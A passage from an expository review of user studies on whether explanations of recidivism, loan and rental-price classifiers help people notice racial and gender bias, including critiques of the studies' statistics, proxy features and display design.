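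The demographic explanation describes the data more than the classifier. The 55% and 40% would be the same for a classifier that learned from the same data but ignored race. The case-based explanation doesn't show the effect of race, because all ten people are the same race as Iliana. Explanations in this style can also hide bias by reporting what happened to similar people instead of what the classifier predicts for them. Correll and colleagues did this deliberately in their most detailed display. It showed how similar candidates had actually done on the bar exam, and many Black men had passed, which made it harder to tell that the classifier would fail them all.

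### What participants judged unfair

In September 2018, Dodge and colleagues recruited 160 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw one style of explanation and one version of the classifier, so about 20 people saw each of the eight combinations. For each of six defendants, participants made their own prediction, saw the classifier's prediction with its explanation, and then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

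Two of the six defendants came from the cases in which changing race flipped the raw-data version's prediction. If all six had been chosen at random, only about 13% of participants would have seen such a case (1 − 0.977⁶). The researchers had good reason to include more, since they wanted to know which explanation styles helped people recognise these cases. But the experiment therefore tests what people notice after someone else has found the affected cases.

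The main comparisons of the fairness ratings are below. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no true effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | p |
|---|---|
| Lower ratings for the raw-data version than for the processed version | 0.03 |
| Lower ratings for cases that flip with race than for other cases | below 0.001 |
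| Gap between flipping and other cases depends on the style | 0.07 |
| Larger gap with what-if statements than with input influence | 0.02 |
| Larger gap with what-if statements than with demographic figures | 0.07 |
| Larger gap with similar cases than with input influence | 0.07 |
| Effect of style on the gap differs between the two versions | 0.66 |

Participants rated the raw-data version of the classifier as less fair, so they did respond to its overall bias. No explanation style stood out as better at exposing this bias. The oversampling may have helped participants notice it, because race could decide the prediction in a third of the cases they saw, compared with 2.3% of the test data.

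The two local styles seemed to work better than the two global ones for revealing unfairness in particular cases, and what-if statements seemed to work best. The evidence is modest, because the overall test of whether style mattered was not significant and only one comparison between styles was. The researchers also expected what-if statements to make the most difference with the raw-data version, but their first analysis did not support this.

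Participants may also have given low ratings because the evidence for the predictions was weak, since all the cases that flip with race are close calls. Dodge and colleagues point out that the case-based style reveals a close call by showing a low percentage of supporting cases. A participant who saw that six of ten identical people had reoffended could reasonably object that this was too few, without thinking about race. An experiment could separate the two reasons by comparing the flipping cases with equally close calls that do not depend on race.

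Participants' comments suggest that both reasons played a part. Someone who saw a what-if statement about race told Dodge and colleagues, "This is racial profiling and inaccurate in my opinion." Someone who saw similar cases complained that there were only 22 of them and that "only a little over 50% reoffended". Such complaints were common with the case-based style, which participants tended to rate as the least fair, though the difference was not quite significant. The researchers found that in 16% of all the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome the classifier predicted. An explanation that shows this may make the classifier seem less fair, but it does not identify group bias.

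The comments on the global styles were more mixed. The demographic figures made one person wonder whether the data were biased. Another, who saw the input influences for the processed version, called it fair "because it doesn't discriminate by race, but rather on age and prior convictions". That is true of the weights, but age and prior convictions could still act as proxies for race.

No group in the experiment saw predictions without explanations, so it can compare the explanation styles with one another but cannot show that any of them is better than a prediction alone. The participants were crowd workers, not the judges who would use such a tool.

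### Views about using race

A what-if statement about race can make a prediction seem unfair only to people who object to the use of race. Dodge and colleagues asked participants to rate the use of race in predicting crime on five scales, such as harmful to beneficial and unethical to ethical. About a third (33.1%) were neutral or favourable on average. They generally gave higher fairness ratings and did not rate the raw-data version as less fair than the processed one.

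When the researchers added these views to their analysis, the effect they had expected became significant (p = 0.03). What-if statements with the raw-data version lowered perceived fairness the most, but only among people who thought it unfair to use race. This makes sense because the statement shows that race changed the prediction, but readers must decide for themselves whether that is wrong.

This result is weaker than it may appear. The researchers analysed individual differences after a simpler analysis failed to show the effect, and they tried several versions of the new analysis. The neutral or favourable third was about 53 people, or six or seven for each combination of style and classifier. Participants answered the questions about race at the end, after judging six defendants, so reading the explanations could have changed what Dodge and colleagues call their "prior positions".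 Someone who had just seen race determine two predictions might have become more hostile to its use.

People who generally approved of using machine learning to support decisions gave higher fairness ratings overall (p < 0.001). The evidence that global explanations raised their ratings further was weaker. Input influence explanations give these people a tidy account of how the classifier works, which may add to their confidence even when one of the weights is for race.

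### Later evidence

A more recent survey found far less support for using race. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked people in the United States which features a recidivism classifier should use. Of the respondents, 91.5% supported using criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and only 6.0% race. The 6% is not directly comparable with the third found by Dodge and colleagues, who counted neutral answers together with favourable ones. Nguyen and colleagues asked which features the classifier should have, and recruited only people with a bachelor's degree. Still, their result suggests that most readers would object if an explanation made it plain that race had decided a prediction.

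Readers may not infer this from the defendants' details alone. In the main part of the same study, 234 participants each judged 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The defendants in each pair had similar criminal records, but a classifier had labelled one low-risk and the other high-risk. In ten of the pairs, they also differed in race, sex and age. Participants who saw only the criminal records called the difference in predictions fair 54.0% of the time, compared with 55.9% for those who also saw race. Chance could easily produce this gap.

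The few participants who mentioned race in their comments mostly said that it should not matter, and then judged the pair on their criminal records. Judging people by their records is sensible, but it reveals little about whether the classifier uses race. A what-if statement explicitly connects race to the prediction, which might be why it had more effect in the 2019 experiment. The two studies are only loosely comparable, though, because Nguyen and colleagues' participants had no evidence that race had caused any of the differences they saw.

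*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), which tested loan decisions, supports the idea that people can recognise the direct use of a protected feature. Explanations helped participants see that a classifier was unfair when it used gender itself, but not when it used a proxy. Participants' own decisions also became less equal between women and men when they had explanations. The 2019 experiment could not have detected this effect because its participants made their predictions before they saw the classifier's.

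Newer methods search for the affected cases. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) checks whether each individual's decision stays the same when only a protected feature changes, and labels the result an agreement or a disagreement. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to the other features to produce rules for where disagreements are most likely. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) looks for inputs where changing protected features produces several clearly different outputs, which a comparison of two versions of a record can miss. It also summarises its findings in a form similar to a decision tree.

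Such a summary would have suited the recidivism classifier well. Its 23 flipping cases had only eight different combinations of features, so a list of eight profiles would have covered them all. For the bar-exam classifier, a rule based on the other features would have to include everybody, because the classifier predicts that Black men fail and everyone else passes, whatever their grades.

These rules still depend on changing the protected feature, so they would not reveal the problem with the bank classifier that uses only income and makes more mistakes in group B. Finding that problem requires figures for whole groups. Some evidence suggests that people without technical training can use such figures. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 70 human-resources employees and job seekers a dashboard of fairness measures for different groups,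 and most of them correctly identified the group at the greatest disadvantage.

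## Loan decisions shown in six explanation displays: understanding, perceived bias and trust

The four explanations of Iliana's prediction contained different information, but the way an explanation looks could matter too, since a designer can present the same numbers as a table, a bar chart or a row of arrows. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, used several common displays to explain the decisions of a loan classifier that favoured men. People who understood the classifier better tended to trust it less, apparently because they were more likely to think it was biased. But the researchers could also raise trust by changing the display, without making the classifier's decisions any fairer.

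### The classifier and the applicants

Kaufman and colleagues trained the classifier on US census records, which contain incomes but no loans, so they used income to decide who would get a loan. By that standard, 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the data would get a loan. The classifier's five features were age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. Its overall accuracy was 81.4%.

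In a test set, the classifier approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. It missed demographic parity by about 23 percentage points, not much more than the 20-point gap in the data. But men were 17 times as likely as women to get a loan with the classifier, compared with just under three times as likely in the data. The classifier also approved 27% of people over 37 and only 5.4% of people under 37.

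The researchers recruited 825 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and kept the answers of 818. About three quarters said they knew nothing about machine learning or were beginners. Each person saw seven scenarios, all with the same style of display. Three were about a man and three about a woman. The seventh showed, side by side, a man and a woman with the same age, education, occupation and working hours, only one of whom got the loan.

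That matched pair is a clear case of individual unfairness, but the researchers had to search the data to find it. A woman refused a loan would not normally see the application of a man whose details were otherwise identical to hers. Every participant saw the pair, so the study did not measure how much bias people would have noticed without it. The scenarios did not include the approval rates for men and women.

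### Six displays of the same decisions

The researchers first catalogued 26 displays from 20 explanation tools, and then chose six that covered most of the differences in design. Participants practised on a classifier that predicts whether someone should wear a coat. In the SHAP waterfall display for one day's weather, the output starts at a base value of 0.638. The three weather features contribute +0.26, −0.12 and +0.08, which brings the prediction to 0.861, apart from rounding. The other displays explain the same prediction differently:

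| Display | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| SHAP waterfall | An arrow for each feature, stacked in steps from the base value to the prediction |
| SHAP force | The same contributions in a single horizontal bar, with the largest nearest the centre |
| ELI5 | A table of contributions, with green rows for positive ones and red rows for negative ones |
| LIME | A two-sided bar chart of contributions, bars for the predicted probabilities and a table of feature values |
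| Ceteris-Paribus | A separate chart for each feature, plotting how the output would change if only that feature changed |
| Anchors | A rule under which the classifier consistently gives the same output, with examples that fit or break the rule |

The first four displays directly show the size and direction of each feature's effect. Readers have to infer these from the Ceteris-Paribus and Anchors displays. For example, a steep line in a Ceteris-Paribus chart suggests that the feature matters a lot.

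Kaufman and colleagues showed the same feature contributions in the same order in every display, so that only the design would differ. Their LIME display therefore has LIME's layout but not necessarily the numbers LIME would have calculated. The study compares how well people read the displays, not how well SHAP and LIME detect bias.

### How the study measured understanding, bias and trust

After each scenario, participants answered three questions testing their understanding: whether the classifier would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features counted for or against approval. The understanding score is the number of correct answers across all scenarios.

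To measure perceived bias, participants were asked whether the classifier included "potentially discriminating factors", used all the features it should, avoided unnecessary ones, and was fair. The score is the number of critical answers. It is a loose measure of group bias, because someone who thinks a lender should look at existing debts could reasonably say the classifier lacked a feature it needed, which would raise the score even if that person had not thought about women and men. The score also doesn't separate suspicion about sex from suspicion about age.

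The trust score adds up five ratings: trust in the classifier to decide on a loan for the participant, trust in it to decide for other people, trust in its training data, belief in its accuracy, and belief that computer models can be trusted with human decisions. The last is a general attitude that seven loan decisions probably wouldn't change much.

About 73 people saw each display. Their average scores were:

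| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The display significantly affected all three scores. With the Ceteris-Paribus and Anchors displays, people understood much less, perceived less bias, and trusted the classifier more. Part of the gap in understanding comes from the test, because two of its three questions are about the strength or direction of a feature's effect, which the other four displays show directly. The researchers acknowledge that Ceteris-Paribus charts aren't meant for ranking features by importance.

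Perceived bias was not especially high with any display, although the classifier strongly favoured men and every participant had seen the matched pair. Even with the SHAP force display, which had the highest score, participants gave the critical answer only about half the time.

The link between understanding and trust comes mostly from differences between the four explicit displays and the other two. Among the four explicit displays, average understanding and average trust are almost unrelated. The two SHAP displays contain the same information and people understood them about equally well, but trust was 6.2 points lower and perceived bias 2.4 points higher with the force display. The researchers do not report a separate test of the difference between these two displays, and with about 73 people per display, some of it could be chance.

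When asked what had helped them judge fairness, 143 people mentioned colour and seven mentioned the base value. Some found SHAP's colours counterintuitive, because red marks a positive contribution and blue a negative one.

### Does noticing bias explain the lower trust?

Across the participants who saw the six displays, understanding and trust had a correlation of −0.28, so people with higher understanding scores tended to trust the classifier somewhat less. Kaufman and colleagues looked for the reason using mediation analysis, which divides the relationship between two variables into an indirect part, which runs through a third variable (the mediator), and a direct part, which does not. The mediator here is perceived bias.

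The results amount to two equations:

perceived bias = constant + 0.27 × understanding

trust = constant + 0.05 × understanding − 2.35 × perceived bias

Suppose one participant scores ten points higher on understanding than another. The first equation predicts that this participant will rate the classifier's bias 2.7 points higher. In the second equation, those 2.7 points lower trust by 6.3 points (2.7 × 2.35), while the ten points of understanding raise it directly by 0.5, for a net fall of 5.8 points. The direct effect of 0.05 per point is too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.49), so if two people perceived the same amount of bias, the one who understood the classifier better would trust it about as much as the other. Perceived bias therefore seems to account for the whole negative relationship between understanding and trust.

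This fits the hopeful argument well, but mediation analysis of these data cannot establish that noticing the bias caused the fall in trust. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a causal reading needs four assumptions. Randomly assigning the first variable secures only two of them, because some other factor could still affect both the mediator and the outcome. The first variable here was people's understanding, which the researchers measured but did not assign. The review *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* treats adjusting for outside factors as essential when no variable in the chain was randomly assigned.

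Outside factors could contribute to these results. People who know more about algorithms may be both better at reading the charts and more suspicious of automated lending. Distrust could also lead to perceived bias, if people who distrust the classifier from the start are quicker to call it biased. Some of the questions overlap. Someone with a low opinion of the classifier would probably disagree that it is fair, which raises their perceived bias score, and that it is accurate, which lowers their trust score. That would make the −2.35 larger in size than the true effect of noticing bias.

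Better understanding can also go with more trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts that explained various predictions, once with an explanatory text by a language model and once without. The scenarios, such as bike rentals and defective circuit boards, were not about bias. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. In a mediation analysis, perceived understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point gain in trust.

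One explanation for the opposite results is that understanding a system lowers trust only when something is wrong with it. That would be a point in favour of explanations, but the two studies differ in other ways. Truss and colleagues asked people how well they understood, whereas Kaufman and colleagues tested them and found a correlation of only 0.33 between how well people thought they understood and their test scores. Truss and colleagues also instructed the language model to end each text with how the system helps users, and to include any known improvements in accuracy. That might raise trust even if people understood the chart no better.

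### Three controlled experiments

Kaufman and colleagues followed the analysis with three experiments, each comparing two groups of about 75 people.

The experiment on explicit values used a version of the Ceteris-Paribus display with added numbers. When readers moved the mouse over a chart, they saw the classifier's prediction and the feature's contribution, such as +0.07 for an age of 55.

For the experiment on fairness, the researchers trained another classifier, constrained to approve women and men at nearly equal rates, and likewise younger and older people. This fair classifier was 79.0% accurate, compared with 81.4% for the biased one, so anyone choosing by overall accuracy would have picked the biased one. One group saw the fair classifier and the other saw the biased one, both through the same new display, which combined LIME's probability bars and table with a bar chart like SHAP's.

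In the experiment on noticing bias, both groups saw the biased classifier, and only the display differed. One version of the combined display had no axes, to make it simpler. The other had extra Ceteris-Paribus charts that appeared when participants hovered over a feature. The researchers expected participants to notice less bias with the extra charts.

The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

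| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit values added | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fair classifier instead of the biased one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Extra charts instead of the simpler display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

All the effects are in the direction the researchers expected, but most are small. With a trust effect of 0.44, a randomly chosen person from the fair classifier's group would report more trust than one from the other group about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With an effect of 0.20, the figure is about 56%.

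The researchers report p-values below 0.001 for every effect on perceived bias and trust, which is surprisingly low for groups of this size. If each person counted once, a d of 0.20 would have a p-value of about 0.22, and a d of 0.44 would have one of about 0.008. The analysis probably treated each person's answers to the seven scenarios as separate observations, which exaggerates the certainty because one person's answers tend to be alike. The effect of explicit values on understanding and the effect of the fair classifier on trust are large enough to remain significant in a stricter test, but the smaller effects may not.

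#### Explicit values

Adding the numbers clearly helped people understand the classifier, and the changes in perceived bias and trust fit the mediation analysis. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the display. But they reused the earlier Ceteris-Paribus group for comparison, so the two groups came from separate surveys and may have differed slightly from the start.

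#### The fair classifier

The comparison with the fair classifier is the study's strongest evidence that trust can follow actual fairness, because it is the only experiment in which the classifier's fairness changed. Both groups of participants saw the same display, so if the display simply made people suspicious, it should have made both groups suspicious. Instead, participants perceived less bias in the fair classifier and trusted it more.

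It is less clear what the participants were responding to. They never saw the approval rates, but they could see that sex had a significant effect on the biased classifier's predictions and not on the fair one's. In this experiment, less reliance on sex coincided with demographic parity, but Deck and colleagues' point about base rates means that the two do not always go together. People might have less trust in a classifier that used sex to equalise approval rates than in one that ignored sex and approved far fewer women. They might also miss bias that worked through a proxy for sex, such as occupation.

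The two classifiers differed in model type and in their decisions about the applicants, as well as in fairness, so people may have trusted the fair one more partly because they agreed with its decisions.

#### The less revealing display

Two displays showed the same biased classifier, one of them with extra charts. The extra charts lowered perceived bias and raised trust, but hardly changed understanding. Trust can therefore rise because bias is harder to notice, so a higher trust score alone does not show that a classifier has become fairer.

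The charts were accurate and relevant. The Ceteris-Paribus chart for sex shows what the output would be for the same applicant with the other sex, as a what-if statement does. In Dodge and colleagues' experiment, what-if statements about race seemed to work best for revealing unfair predictions. They may have worked better than these charts because they put the decisive change into words, whereas a reader of the charts has to find it among five features. Correll and colleagues raised trust in an unfair classifier by adding accurate information that was irrelevant to its bias. Kaufman and colleagues' result suggests that even relevant information can have this effect if it makes a display more complicated.

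This could happen even if an organisation did not intend to deceive anyone. A design team that tested several displays and kept the one users trusted most could easily end up with the one in which bias was hardest to see.

### Sex as a listed feature

Bias was unusually easy to suspect in this study because sex was one of only five features and appeared in every scenario. Kaufman and colleagues point out that gender bias in AI is a well-known issue, so the word "sex" alone may have prompted people to look for it. A participant could truthfully answer that the classifier included a potentially discriminating factor just by reading the list of features, without understanding their contributions.

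This also affected judgements of the fair classifier. Some participants considered it discriminatory simply because sex and age were among its inputs. All 19 non-binary participants thought their classifier was discriminatory, whether it was the biased one or the fair one. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the data listed everyone as male or female and the fairness constraint did not cover how the classifier would treat anyone else.

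A real lender's classifier might use dozens of features and leave out sex. The displays would then be longer, and readers would have no obvious word to look for. Fewer people would probably notice bias in those conditions, but the study cannot show how many.

### Trust in a classifier that would approve you

Participants also said whether they thought the classifier would give them a loan. They expected approval in 52% of cases, and in another 34% they expected a refusal and thought it would be correct. Trust was significantly higher when people expected approval. It was also higher, though by less than half as much, when they expected a refusal they agreed with.

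Kaufman and colleagues combined the two into what they call behavioural alignment, which had an effect of 1.26 on trust and −0.98 on perceived bias. These effects are several times larger than those of changing the display, but they are less comparable than they look because the researchers did not assign people's expectations. Someone who already trusts the classifier may be more likely to expect a good result from it. Agreeing that a refusal would be correct is also, by definition, close to trusting the classifier. Still, the finding matches the earlier experiment, in which people thought an algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour. It suggests that people who benefit from a bias are the most likely to overlook it.

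An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023), measured trust through choices instead of ratings. Participants chose between two investment models, one that gave men and women the same return and one that favoured one gender but had a higher average return. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone, while the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women. Participants saw each gender's return directly, so they did not have to infer the bias from explanations of single decisions.

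When the bias was in their favour, men investing for themselves chose the fair model 17.3% of the time and women 26.1%. When the bias was against them, the figures rose to 49.6% and 68.5%. The biased model often paid better, so preferring it was not irrational, but this preference means that people may recognise a bias and accept it.

The effect of the display was inconsistent. In the first experiment, participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when the returns appeared as text and 34.8% of the time when they appeared as bar charts. In a later experiment, which tested more designs with fewer combinations of returns, the difference was slight and in the other direction (41.0% for text and 42.7% for bar charts). Gaba and colleagues argue that the two experiments are not directly comparable, but the results do not support a general rule that text makes people care more about fairness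 than charts do.

A written warning had a larger effect. People chose the fair model 38.0% of the time with bar charts alone, and 54.2% of the time when a label above the biased model described it as unfair to a specific gender. When the researchers put the same label above the fair model, people chose that model only 25.4% of the time, although its bars were the same height for men and women.

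## Loan predictions biased by gender or by a stand-in for gender

Kaufman and colleagues included sex among their loan classifier's features, but US law bars lenders from considering gender, so an explanation of a compliant lender's classifier would not list gender as a feature. The classifier may still treat women worse through a proxy feature, such as the college an applicant attended. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, compares bias through gender itself with bias through a proxy.

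### A gender version and a college version

Goyal and colleagues began with about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper, which borrowers had either repaid on time or fallen behind on. The records did not include gender, so the researchers assigned it such that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They also assigned each borrower a college. Some women were assigned to women's colleges, and most of the mixed colleges had a fairly even gender balance. All the colleges had similar national rankings, so quality was not a good reason to prefer one to another.

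The researchers then trained logistic regressions on 14 real features of each loan plus one invented feature, either gender or college. The gender version learned to predict late payment for women, and the college version for graduates of women's colleges. College was the only strong proxy for gender in the data. Attendance at any of the women's colleges had a correlation of at least 0.27 with gender, while no other numerical feature had a correlation above 0.014.

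The study recruited 350 participants in the United States through Prolific. Each participant judged ten applicants, answered a survey, read information about the classifier's bias, and judged ten more. Each set of ten had five women and five men, and the classifier predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time. Participants saw five of the real features (loan amount, purpose, occupation, employment status and state), the applicant's gender or college, and the prediction. Of the participants, 206 also saw a feature attribution, with a blue bar for each feature that counted towards repayment on time and a red bar for each that counted towards late payment. Participants then made their own prediction on a five-point scale, and the researchers treated a prediction of repayment on time as accepting the applicant.

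Goyal and colleagues measured demographic parity as the acceptance rate for women divided by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and the classifier's ratio was 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. A single decision can change an individual's score considerably. Someone who copied all the classifier's predictions but accepted three women instead of two would score 1 instead of 0.67.

### What the explanations changed

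The table compares people with and without explanations on the first ten applicants, before anyone had mentioned bias. A dagger marks differences with a p-value below 0.0175, the threshold for significance after correcting for testing many outcomes.

| Effect of adding explanations | Gender version | College version |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the system as fair to both genders (1 to 5) | −0.89† | +0.11 |
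| People who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it | +33 points† | −3 points |
| Parity ratio of people's own decisions | −0.13† | −0.10† |
| Women accepted | −13 points† | −7 points† |
| Men accepted | −4 points | 0 points |
| Accuracy | +4 points† | +2 points† |
| Good borrowers refused | +7 points† | +3 points |
| Late payers accepted | −10 points† | −4 points |

Explanations lowered perceived fairness by almost a full point on a five-point scale in the gender version but had no clear effect on it in the college version. The parity of participants' decisions, however, fell by similar amounts in both versions, almost entirely because participants accepted fewer women. Each participant judged five women, so a fall of 13 percentage points means about two fewer acceptances for every three participants, and a fall of 7 points means about one fewer.

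Participants still made more equal decisions than the classifier did, with or without explanations. But explanations led them to correct less of its bias than they did when they saw only its predictions.

### Why accuracy rose as parity fell

The gain in accuracy follows from how the researchers built the data, so it should not be read as compensation for the loss of parity. They had added a gender or a college that was not in the records, so they could not simply check decisions against the original repayments. Instead, they estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time from the real features and the invented one together.

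Suppose half of all borrowers repay on time, and the real features of one loan suggest a 55% chance of repayment, or odds of 1.22 to 1. In the invented data, men's odds of repaying are 60 to 40. Labelling this borrower a man therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the chance to 65%, while labelling the same borrower a woman divides the odds by 1.5 and lowers the chance to 45%. The most accurate policy is then to accept the man and refuse the woman, although their loans are identical.

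Accuracy here partly measures agreement with a gender gap that the researchers added to imitate biased historical records. The two error rates are based on the same estimates. A real lender with such records could see the same improvement and conclude that explanations had made its staff better at their jobs.

### Seeing gender in the name of a college

The attributions below are invented. They are for an applicant who the college version predicts will pay late, and omit the nine features participants could not see.

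| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Loan amount: $4,799 | +0.10 |
| Purpose: debt consolidation | −0.05 |
| Employment: employed | +0.15 |
| Occupation: teacher's aide | −0.10 |
| State: Nevada | +0.05 |
| College: Bryn Mawr | −0.35 |
| Total | −0.20 |

Without the last bar, the total would be +0.15 and the classifier would predict repayment on time. In the gender version, the last bar would read "Gender: female", and most readers would know what to object to. In the college version, the reader has to know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college. Because the classifier might penalize only Bryn Mawr, the reader also has to notice over several applicants that other women's colleges get red bars while mixed colleges get blue ones. Finally, the reader has to know enough about the colleges' rankings to rule out that the women's colleges get red bars because they are worse.

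Many participants seem to have accepted the innocent explanation. Without attributions, they relied on their own ideas about colleges, and one had never heard of Kenyon. With attributions, their opinions of the colleges tended to match the attributions. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", and another wrote that a coeducational college "is listed as a good one". The attributions had given them a reason for the prediction that sounded like common sense. Participants who generally trusted AI were more likely to rate the college version as fair, but general trust was not significantly associated with ratings of the gender version.

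*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proves that, under its definition, a feature can be a proxy only relative to background knowledge that mentions the protected feature. Its explanations list a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. In an example based on a German credit dataset, a man called Yahya is a good credit risk because of his age, savings, loan duration, marital status (single) and purpose (a car). The explanation doesn't list gender, but it can apply only to men because the dataset has no single women borrowing to buy a car. A reader who doesn't know this about the dataset can't tell from the explanation that it is linked to gender.

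They also show that two classifiers can make identical decisions about every real applicant while only one fails the test of changing the protected feature. Suppose one classifier approves single men who want a car, and another approves anyone single who wants a car. They approve the same people in this dataset because it contains no single women who want a car. Changing the gender on Yahya's record would flip the first classifier's decision but not the second's. Single women do buy cars, so the two classifiers could disagree about new applicants.

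In this example, "single" and "car" reveal gender only when combined. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) mentions browsing history as another combination that can reveal gender. Such combinations are particularly hard to see when each feature has a separate bar. Some new explanation tools do not try to detect them. *ReasonX* (2026) looks for bias by checking whether the protected feature changes in a what-if statement and, according to its documentation, leaves out proxies.

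Statistics can supply some of the missing knowledge, but a simple correlation may understate how much a feature reveals about gender. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and 10% of the women and none of the men attended a women's college. Anyone who attended one is certainly a woman, yet the correlation between attendance and gender is only 0.23, because most women did not attend one. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test that looks for the value of a feature at which group membership is most concentrated, instead of averaging over all values. Sharma works for the lender Upstart and so has a practical interest in which features lenders can keep.

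The test also adjusts for the size of the group. If a lender flagged a feature only when some value of it implied a 95% chance of belonging to a group, the evidence would have to multiply the odds of membership by 19 for a group that made up half of applicants, and by about 614 for a group that made up 3%. Sharma instead requires the same strength of evidence for every group. Such a test would flag the women's colleges, and a lender could put the result next to the bar. The result would not show whether using the feature was unfair, because credit scores also differ between groups and lenders generally regard them as acceptable.

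### Recognising unfairness and deciding less fairly

A hidden proxy can explain why people failed to resist the bias in the college version, but not why people who saw explanations in the gender version still accepted fewer women even though they rated the system as much less fair.

Part of the reason may be that the survey and the decisions called for different judgments. Someone can think that a system is unfair to women in general and still believe that a particular woman will pay late, since the attribution shows several features besides her gender that point to late payment. One participant acknowledged the gender bar but wrote that the "negatives aside from gender" still pointed to late payment. This can be a sensible way to use an explanation. If the remaining bars add up to a negative number, the prediction is still late payment without gender, although the sum is only approximate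 because the display omits nine features.

Other participants did not add up the bars without gender. Even after learning about the bias, one agreed that a woman would be late repaying her loan because she had "more negatives than positives", although her positives would have outweighed her negatives without the gender bar. Another supposed that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise unfair predictions instead of challenging them.

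The averages may also combine people whom the explanations helped to correct the bias with people who followed the classifier more closely. Participants who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to predict that she would repay on time or to choose the neutral answer, so explanations probably did help some of them. The researchers also counted every neutral answer as agreement with the classifier. A participant who saw the red bar for gender and chose "neutral" out of distrust for the prediction would therefore count as refusing the woman. The published averages do not show how much of the fall in parity came from such answers.

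An experiment on price estimates offers a possible mechanism. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people advice from an AI system, with or without feature attributions. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which directly reduced how often people abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice. But this perceived transparency also increased their trust in the system's competence and their sense that the system was responsible for the result, both of which were associated with following more wrong advice. The effect through responsibility fits the loan experiment better than the effect through trust. There, explanations of the version biased by gender made people less inclined to say that the system worked well, yet they accepted its predictions about women more often.

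### Telling people about the bias

After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told everyone that the classifier had accepted 60% of the men and 40% of the women. They said this broke the 80% rule, a US guideline that a disadvantaged group's rate should be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. Some people who had the college version also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The rest of the college group read only a general warning about proxies, with postcode standing in for race as the example. Nobody saw the chart without the bias figures, so the effect of the chart alone is unknown.

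The table shows how people's answers changed from the first ten applicants to the second.

| Version and explanations | What people learned | Fairness rating | Women accepted | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, without | Bias | −0.29 | +6 points | +0.09 |
| Gender, with | Bias | −0.01 | +8 points† | +0.09 |
| College, without | Bias | −0.21 | +3 points | +0.04 |
| College, without | Bias and college chart | −0.42† | +8 points | +0.06 |
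| College, with | Bias | −0.43† | +7 points† | +0.10† |
| College, with | Bias and college chart | −0.66† | +10 points† | +0.16† |

The most encouraging result is in the last row, where people who had the bars, the bias figures and the college chart became more critical of the classifier and accepted more women. But explanations had already lowered their parity, so part of this gain only reversed that drop. Compared with people who had neither explanations nor information about the bias, they knew much more about the bias and rated the classifier as less fair, but made roughly the same decisions. Their parity was only 0.03 higher, which could easily be chance, and their fairness ratings were 0.46 points lower. With the gender version, parity was 0.01 higher and fairness ratings were 1.01 points lower.

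The daggers are weak evidence that disclosure works only together with explanations. The group that saw the college chart without explanations had 48 people, and its gain of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.05, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the 0.16 in the last row. The experiment also had no group that judged the second ten applicants without any disclosure. The survey in between asked whether the system was fair across genders, and that question alone could have made people more careful.

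Participants' comments suggest why even full information had a limited effect. Some used the college chart to overturn predictions about women. Many acknowledged the bias but still chose "neutral" or agreed that the woman would be late, and some could not remember which colleges were women's colleges. Participants also judged applicants one at a time, so those who wanted to accept more women could not compare them to pick the strongest. A lender could label women's colleges in the display so that people need not remember them, but this would not help them choose whom to accept.

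### Biased advice about room prices

Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, found a similar effect of explanations on racial bias. Their 459 participants acted as travel agents bidding for Airbnb rooms in New York. A bid succeeded if it was at least the host's real price, and lower successful bids earned more. Most participants saw price predictions from an AI system trained to have either a large or a very small racial gap in its predictions. Half of these systems came with SHAP attributions, which coloured each feature red or blue. With the more biased system, the colours consistently showed that being Black lowered a host's predicted price.

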